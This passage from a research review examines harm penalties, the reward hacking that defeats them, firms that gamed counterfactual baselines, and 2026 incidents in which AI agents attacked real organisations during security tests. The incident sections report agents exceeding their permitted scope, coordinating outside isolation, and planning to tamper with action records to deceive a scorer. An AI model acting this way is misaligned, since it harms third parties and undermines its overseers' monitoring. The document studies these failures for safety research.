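In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a larger test on Conway's Game of Life. In this game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbours determines its state at the next step. The agent can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns points by building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and must then find the exit. The board also contains green patterns that a careless agent easily destroys. Some levels also have *spawners*, which keep producing random yellow growth.

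After each episode, the researchers compared the board with how it would have looked without the agent. Because yellow growth is random, they averaged each version over 1,000 further steps. They kept this measure out of training, since an agent trained on it would only have learned to score well on it. The training penalty instead used the starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ in reward for every cell that changed from its starting state and got λ back when it restored the cell. The agent's own goal cells were exempt.

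On boards without spawners, the penalty worked to some extent. In removal tasks, raising λ from 0 to 2 lowered the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.10 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task that the agent completed fell from 0.76 to 0.53. With spawners, the same removal task gave these results:

| λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
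| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A yellow score of about 0.1 is sampling noise, so the unpenalized agent did no measurable damage to the yellow patterns. At λ = 0.5, the agent destroyed nearly all of them. Every new yellow cell is a change from the starting state, so the agent could lower its penalty by destroying new growth or the spawners. Its average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. At λ = 1.5, the damage almost disappeared, but only because the agent barely acted.

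If the researchers had checked only the green patterns, a λ of 0.5 would have looked like a reasonable choice, because damage fell slightly and the agent still did most of its task. Harm increased for the patterns whose natural changes the baseline had left out. The agent was a small neural network with no memory, so an agent doesn't need to plan far ahead or understand the penalty to lower measured harm while causing more actual damage.

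The effect varied with the task. When the agent had to build patterns instead of removing them, damage to yellow cells stayed at about 0.1 up to λ = 1. The tasks may differ because an agent trained to remove red cells has already learned how to destroy yellow ones. In levels where the agent only had to walk to the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

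Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife in 2020, using a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. Because AUP uses a stepwise baseline, the agent isn't penalized for the growth of yellow cells. The researchers reported that the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This result supports Turner's case for using arbitrary auxiliary goals.

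### Penalties on counterfactual harm

Experiments with penalties on counterfactual harm are rarer than those with impact penalties, and most involve medical decisions. The aripiprazole study by Richens and colleagues found a 90% cut in expected harm for a 2% loss of effect. It involved a single decision, so no earlier action could have shifted the baseline. The researchers also estimated harm with the same fitted model they used to choose the dose, so the study did not check that estimate independently.

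Sean Vaskov, Wilko Schwarting and Chris Baker applied the idea to vehicles in *Do No Harm* (2024). They limited counterfactual harm relative to a safe default policy, so that an agent isn't held responsible for a violation that was already unavoidable when it started. In simulations of a rover driving on a road with uncertain friction and a tractor-trailer parking, their method learned safer policies than other methods that train agents under safety constraints.

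*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to learn a policy from existing records instead of by trial and error. The designers choose a reference action, such as the mildest treatment. For each recorded decision, they estimate the *harm rate*, the probability that the patient would have done better under the reference action. They then subtract λ times this rate from the recorded outcome and train the policy on the adjusted data.

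As with the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare, the data don't settle how a patient's outcomes under the two actions are related, so the method has to assume this. If both outcomes follow a normal distribution, then

harm rate = Φ( (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₀² − 2ρs₁s₀) )

where m₁ and m₀ are the average outcomes under the chosen and the reference action, s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The records can provide every quantity except ρ. For example, suppose the chosen treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5 and 13% if ρ is 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the harm rate approaches zero, although the records stay the same.

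The main test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of data each and four possible treatments. The researchers trained policies with ρ set to 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the range of results across these three values.

| λ | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
| 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |

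At λ = 7, the harm rate fell by between 71% and 76%, while the outcome fell by between 16% and 19%. The treatments in the records had a worse outcome (3.35) and a higher harm rate (38%). The results vary little with ρ. However, the unpenalized policy has a harm rate of 26.8% for all three values of ρ, and the formula would normally give a different rate for each. The researchers may therefore have varied ρ in training but not in the evaluation. If so, the small variation is less reassuring.

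The experiment also has no hidden measure of harm for these patients, because it uses the same kind of estimate for both the penalty and the result. Two smaller simulations did have one, because the researchers generated both outcomes for every simulated person. The penalized policy had the lowest true harm in both simulations, which is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold.

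The agent could in principle influence its own baseline, much as in the spillway example, by putting patients in a condition where the reference action does badly. The evaluation on HIV patients could not have detected this. It uses the recorded months in which the actual treatment matched the policy's choice, and gives more weight to treatments that were rare in the records. This corrects for the choice made in each month, but not for how the policy would have changed the patients' condition in later months.

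### Regulations with loopholes

Language models can look for exploits in rules written in ordinary language. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. The 32 historical settings use real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and drug patents, from which the researchers removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 synthetic settings contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the remaining 20 move the synthetic settings into invented worlds.

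The trained model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model. It reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, and writes a plan. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into predefined actions, works out their consequences from fixed rules and computes a score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch in plain language, and any later plan that violates a patch receives no reward. Other plans receive more reward the higher they rank among the plans written at the same time, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.

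Liu and colleagues then checked the plans against the amendments they had removed. *Recall* is the share of these amendments for which the model found the loophole, and *precision* is the share of its plans that match an amendment. All methods in the table were allowed the same number of plans.

| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
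| Untrained model, all plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained model, with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, no training | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical settings, but a model without this training found nearly as many when it wrote enough plans, and did better in the invented worlds. Most of the ability to find these loopholes was therefore present before this training, and some of it may come from text about the real cases. Training still added some general ability, since the best version trained only on the historical settings beat versions trained directly on the other two sets by more than 15 percentage points. However, choosing the best version after seeing the results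 favours this finding.

In the experiment closest to testing a harm penalty, Liu and colleagues multiplied only the losses for bad outcomes, by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20, in all historical settings. In the social media setting, for example, the model originally earns 20 points if content reaches its audience, loses 10 if content is removed and loses 100 if an account is suspended. Higher factors delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat. Even at 20 times the original penalties, the model rediscovered most of the loopholes.

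This is expected if the strategies avoid the listed losses. Suppose one plan earns 300 points without any loss, and another earns 400 but leads to a suspension, which carries a 100-point penalty. Both score 300. If the penalty is 20 times higher, the first still scores 300 and the second scores −1,600. The higher penalty makes the model choose the plan that avoids suspension, but it doesn't affect how much that plan defeats the purpose of the rules.

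The design of the experiment may also have contributed to the flat result. Rewards depend on how plans rank, so a larger penalty has an effect only if it changes their order. Recall counts the kinds of loopholes found, so it could stay the same even if the plans became less damaging. The penalties apply to a fixed list of events, regardless of what would have happened otherwise, so the sweep doesn't test counterfactual harm.

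Liu and colleagues also tried several ways of restraining the training in three of the historical settings. Without any of them, average recall was 0.70. Making the model's writing less random worked best, lowering recall to 0.57. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model gave recall between 0.67 and 0.73. If each setting has ten amendments, as the one on airline tickets does, even the drop to 0.57 amounts to only about four loopholes out of thirty. The KL result is unsurprising because the original model already finds over half of the historical loopholes, so staying close to it provides little protection.

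Patches had mixed results. In five settings, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores peaked early in most of them, but the model kept finding new loopholes, including 65 in the airline setting. Later plans often reused the same trick in a form that complied with the patches' wording. Still, the share of plans that passed had fallen to zero by the last round in four of the five settings, so the accumulated patches may eventually have blocked almost everything the model proposed. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

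All these figures depend on Gemini-3-flash, which simulates the consequences and decides whether a strategy matches an amendment. To check whether the trained model was exploiting the simulator instead of the regulations, Liu and colleagues asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher. The model couldn't predict reliably, which suggests that it hadn't learned how the simulator scores plans. People who checked the simulator's translations of plans into actions accepted 89.8% of them. They also agreed with 93 of 100 verdicts on matches, after a third person settled cases where the first two disagreed.

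The matching may still be generous. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments. Part of that plan was advice to compare total costs, including fuel surcharges, something a careful traveller would do anyway. A long plan that mentions many tactics can therefore get high recall without any evidence that its tactics would work.

### Which flaw an agent finds first

A harm measure with several flaws raises the question of which one an agent will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a small language model that answered maths problems and received its reward from another language model acting as a judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues examined 14 kinds of worthless answer and predicted which one would take over from its *exposure*:

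exposure = answers per training step × share that are of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

Lyu and colleagues trained the model 36 times against seven different judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 of these runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the correct kind in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's habits alone in 2. For ten further runs, they recorded their predictions before training, and nine were correct.

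Suppose the reservoir agent learned by trial and error in the same way, with 256 attempts per training step. It opens the drainage cut in 0.1% of attempts, and the harm measure always misses the spoiled wells. It floods an orchard in 2% of attempts, and the measure misses this 40% of the time. The exposures are 256 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.26 for the cut and 256 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 2.05 for the orchard. If the pattern holds for harm measures, the agent will learn to flood orchards first, although the measure is worse at detecting spoiled wells. Designers who tested only the measure, and not how often the agent causes each harm, would mistakenly fix the detection of spoiled wells first.

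A more accurate measure isn't necessarily safer. One judge correctly assessed 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, and another 93.3%. In training on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted some of the worthless answers far more often, which its accuracy on ordinary answers didn't show.

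Repairing the judge's worst flaw may also just lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the kind of answer that had taken over in an earlier run, another kind took over only 10 or 20 training steps later than the first had. In some runs, a second kind replaced the first even without a repair. Once nearly all answers are worthless, the model gains most from the kind the judge accepts most often.

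The results come from a single small model, and the researchers had to plant the worthless answers in its earlier training data. Without that planting, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Exposure also describes an agent that must find a flaw by chance before it can learn to use it. An agent that plans with a good world model could work out where the drainage cut leads and what the harm measure omits, and exploit the flaw on its first attempt.

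### Whether exploitation grows with capability

The clearest evidence that stronger agents exploit more comes from studying misspecified rewards in general, not harm penalties. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt varied the size of the agent's network, its training time and the precision of its actions and observations in four environments. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, behaviour shifted sharply once capability passed a threshold.

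SocioHack shows no such trend. Liu and colleagues repeated the historical experiment with four other open-weight models. Two models from one family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, rediscovered 51.9% and 51.6% of the loopholes. Two from another family, also of different sizes, rediscovered 46.3% and 46.9%. The main model rediscovered more, 61.25%, but it belongs to a different generation, so its size may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues don't claim a scaling law, and they didn't test closed frontier models. Recall may also be a poor measure of what greater capability adds, because it counts only loopholes that regulators had already found.

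In SafeLife, the damage caused by agents trained without a penalty fell by 30% to 50% early in training as they learned to focus on their goals. After that, they kept getting better at their tasks but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the remaining damage to mistakes, which should become less common as agents gain skill, but more of it to rewards that give the agent no reason to avoid damage.

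Lyu and colleagues found an effect that could work in the opposite direction. Their model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had usually failed to solve before this training. Their training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. Few answers to hard problems earned any reward, so a worthless answer that the judge accepted stood out and affected the model about 2.6 times as much as it did on easy problems. A stronger model would find more of the problems easy and might exploit the judge less, at least until it faced harder ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

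None of these experiments trained a highly capable agent on an explicit penalty for counterfactual harm. The agents in the grids and SafeLife were weak, and their penalties measured changes to the world or to their own options. The policy for HIV patients had a counterfactual harm penalty, but it chose among four treatments and learned from fixed records. The language models in SocioHack could write open-ended plans, but their penalties applied only to listed events. A direct test would need an agent that can plan many steps ahead and change what would happen if it did nothing. It would also need a record of actual harm that the agent never receives, and the researchers would have to vary the agent's capability while keeping the penalty the same.

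## Observed cases: firms measured against a baseline, and AI agents in 2026

There is no well-documented case of a capable AI agent exploiting an explicit harm penalty outside an experiment, but two other kinds of case provide indirect evidence. Regulators and grid operators have long paid firms for staying below a counterfactual baseline, and some firms responded by raising the baseline. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during security tests, and the agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of how they judged what they were doing.

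### Waste gas and carbon credits

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant. Over 20 years it warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. Factories can burn it cheaply. Under Joint Implementation, a scheme of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a factory that did so earned credits:

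credits = emissions without the project − emissions with the project

Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and let the country that bought it emit one tonne more. Suppose a factory would have released all its HFC-23 without the credits. It earns 1.2 million credits if it makes and burns 100 tonnes, and 2.4 million if it makes and burns 200, although its own emissions are zero either way. The harm comes from the buyers of the extra credits, who can emit another 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

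Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent waste gas. Once these projects could earn credits by producing more waste gas, all of them raised production to unprecedented levels. The three large projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Output of the factories' main products did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so ordinary business growth doesn't explain the extra gas. Kollmuss conceded in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that researchers could not prove fraud, only that production rose as soon as the extra gas earned credits.

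An older scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), paid for similar projects in developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* compares periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they could not, and reports significantly less HFC-23 in the periods without credits. Factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At those prices, destroying one extra tonne of HFC-23 cost less than €12,000 and earned credits worth about €288,000.

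The same article describes a study with a milder conclusion. Some factories increased their refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years the CDM used to set its baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the errors may have cancelled out across the scheme. The factories that raised their output in those years were still in much the same position as a reservoir agent whose default depends on a five-year average.

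Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that Joint Implementation credits may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of additional emissions. This figure covers every type of project, so the deliberate production of waste gas can account for only part of it. They recommended international oversight. Regulators could also limit the gas that earns credits to a historical level, but the CDM factories show that this works only if firms can't influence that level.

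### Stadium lights before an emergency

Grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity when supply is short. To calculate the savings, the operator has to estimate how much the customer would otherwise have used. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US electricity markets, describes in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) how a company called Enerwise manipulated such an estimate in Baltimore. Enerwise signed up customers for a programme run by the grid operator PJM and shared the payments with them. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park.

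PJM allowed several ways of estimating a customer's normal use. Under the one that Enerwise mostly chose in 2009,

measured reduction = use in the hours around the emergency − use during the emergency

Suppose a stadium normally draws 6 megawatts and cuts this to 2 in an emergency. The true reduction is 4. If the staff first switch on enough equipment to draw 8 megawatts, the measured reduction is 6. The grid still gains only 4, and it has to supply 2 more just before a shortage.

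Stadium staff testified that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events. That August, the staff ran the stadium lights and air handlers before a test, then switched them off 15 minutes before it began. They also raised the stadium's consumption before three real emergencies in 2010. On one of those days, PJM announced an emergency that would start two hours later, and soon after, witnesses saw the lights come on at Camden Yards although the baseball team had no game.

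The manoeuvre inflated the measured reduction but earned nothing. In 2009 Enerwise's other customers had cut their electricity use so much that Enerwise would have met its commitment anyway. In 2010 PJM noticed the unusual consumption and refused to use the same-day comparison, but the stadium still met its commitment of 4.3 megawatts by another method. Enerwise had to give up $20,726 in profits, but these came from promising a backup generator that the stadium couldn't run reliably. An engineer had fixed the generator temporarily so that it would work on the day of the test.

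In the spring of 2009, PJM had introduced tests and a charge of 120% of the revenue for any shortfall. Before that, a company that fell short paid no penalty, so the extra consumption may have been insurance against the new charge. Enerwise neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules, but it agreed to pay a $780,000 fine, spend $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls, and report on its compliance. Better meters alone would not have solved the problem, because the existing meters had correctly recorded the stadium's electricity use.

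In another case, raising a baseline did bring in money. A New England programme paid customers for taking less electricity from the grid than a baseline set for each of them. FERC (2013) held that consultants had helped a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, to manipulate its baseline. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the scheme brought in payments without reducing the electricity taken from the grid. The mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million fine and return about $2.8 million in profits, also without admitting or denying the allegations.

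### How far firms resemble agents

These firms had the same opportunity as the reservoir agent that disables the spillway. Their payment depended on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could observe, and their own earlier conduct affected that estimate. They didn't have to falsify any readings. The stadium staff needed no special skill either, so an agent may not have to be very capable to raise a baseline once it understands how the calculation works. SocioHack, in which language models searched regulations for loopholes, suggests that current models can understand such rules.

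However, the firms earned money for measured reductions, whereas a harm penalty takes reward away for measured harm. Credits have no upper limit, so a factory gains from every additional tonne of waste gas. A harm penalty can't fall below zero, so an agent with no penalty left gains nothing from lowering the baseline further, unless designers also reward it for benefits.

The baselines also differ. PJM used recent consumption in place of a forecast, so a customer could influence the comparison by turning on the stadium lights. An initial-inaction baseline comes from a simulation in which nobody does this. This protection requires a good enough simulation of the world, and neither PJM nor the climate regulators had such a model of each customer or factory.

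The law could also punish firms outside the payment formula. Enerwise's fine was almost 38 times the profits it gave up, and investigators could question its staff under oath. A fine deters an AI agent only if it lowers the agent's reward or leads designers to change the agent. Detection also relied on outside evidence, such as witnesses who knew the baseball schedule. Since only detected cases become public, neither case shows how often firms with the same opportunity manipulate their baselines.

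### The attack on Hugging Face

As far as is publicly known, no developer trained any of the AI systems in the 2026 incidents on an explicit harm penalty, though OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the main model in the largest incident. The incidents therefore can't show whether agents exploit harm penalties, or whether a penalty would have prevented them. They do show how agents judged matters that a harm penalty would depend on, such as whether a target is real and whether its owner has agreed to the attack.

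In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

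According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined the attack anyway. They had been instructed to use only one specified weakness in a test program, and warned that any other approach would fail. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

Earlier accounts had been more charitable. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious, but he was describing the intrusion mostly from the victim's side. The agents' actions were compatible with several beliefs, and their written reasoning made one of them much more likely. Such reasoning isn't a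 perfect record of what caused an action, but admissions that an act is out of scope are hard to explain as excuses.

The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have gotten full marks, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did next, including the attack, was an effort to learn about this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. An agent that overestimates how strict a harm measure is might likewise cause damage while trying to defeat it.

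Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 participants that joined at the peak of the attack. The labels overlap:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
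| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 puts more weight on the search for solutions. Most agents showed both motives, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. In both accounts, the agents treated Hugging Face's losses as unimportant to their goal and did not set out to damage the company. A harm penalty is meant to address this situation.

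OpenAI also found that training had probably contributed. In some training tasks, the tools a model needed were missing or broken, and the model earned reward when it solved the task by tampering with its surroundings. This tampering became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The tests added pressure too, because some tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

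Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "already near zero". When penalties apply to each agent separately, an agent that expects to score nothing and values the success of others may accept a penalty that would deter it if it were working alone.

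At least 20% of the agents also expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. If harm were measured from such records, agents would have the same reason to alter them.

The transcripts behind these findings were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The investigators caught several errors in this analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also warned that the analysing agents tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they studied, which would make the attackers look better than they were.

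### Real targets in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems, but they had been told they were in a simulation. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the simulation had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

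| Model | View of the target | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually recognised a real system | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Suspected the real internet, then decided it was a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | Assumed a simulation, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped, after it had already broken in |

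Mythos 5 came closest to the reservoir agent that mistakes a real dam for a test. It released harmful software to the public, and the software ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". But it then took the systems' 2026 date and some unfamiliar security certificates as signs that the environment was staged. It never reconsidered, even when automated scanners began to install the software, because it took them for part of the exercise.

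In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but wrongly decided that it must be part of the exercise. It therefore saw the attack as real but permitted, as when a company hires someone to test its locks. The internal research model, by contrast, treated its actions as harmless while it believed the targets were simulated, and it stopped once it found evidence that they were real.

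Anthropic saw no sign that any of these models was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That description fits the internal research model well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic acknowledges that three models in three different scenarios are too few to establish a trend.

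The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar incident in August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had open access to the internet and some safety filters were off. The activity took place on 25–28 July, according to a passage from the institute's technical report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents' attempts on real people and organisations failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

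AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. But nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do online, as the legal news service Out-Law reported, so they had to work out where the exercise ended. AISI listed the missing instructions among the possible causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". That alone doesn't show that the agents expected AISI to object, because many cyberattacks involve deceiving the target.

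### Measured harm in these incidents

A harm penalty based on the agent's own beliefs would have done little to restrain Mythos 5, which had convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Computing harm as if everything were real might have helped, since the model had already judged that the act would be wrong if it were real. But the task was to attack a simulated company, and the same rule would penalize every such attack. Designers of such tests would have to exempt certain targets, and someone other than the agent would have to choose them.

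An exemption like this would also have to account for Opus 4.7's reasoning. An intrusion the owner has agreed to does not harm the owner, so a model that assumes consent can describe a real attack as harmless. To prevent this, designers could state the limits explicitly. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests, its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of a finished product, which include directions to stay within bounds. Several things changed at once, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

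The agents that attacked Hugging Face already recognised the attack as wrong, so neither a simulation nor assumed consent was the main problem, and a penalty could in principle have given their judgement some weight. But with 700 agents, the penalty would have run into the same difficulty as with the two reservoirs that flood one village. If the attack would have gone the same way without any one agent, each agent's measured harm is zero. The few agents that made the decisive discoveries might have been penalised, but only if no other agent would soon have made the same discovery.
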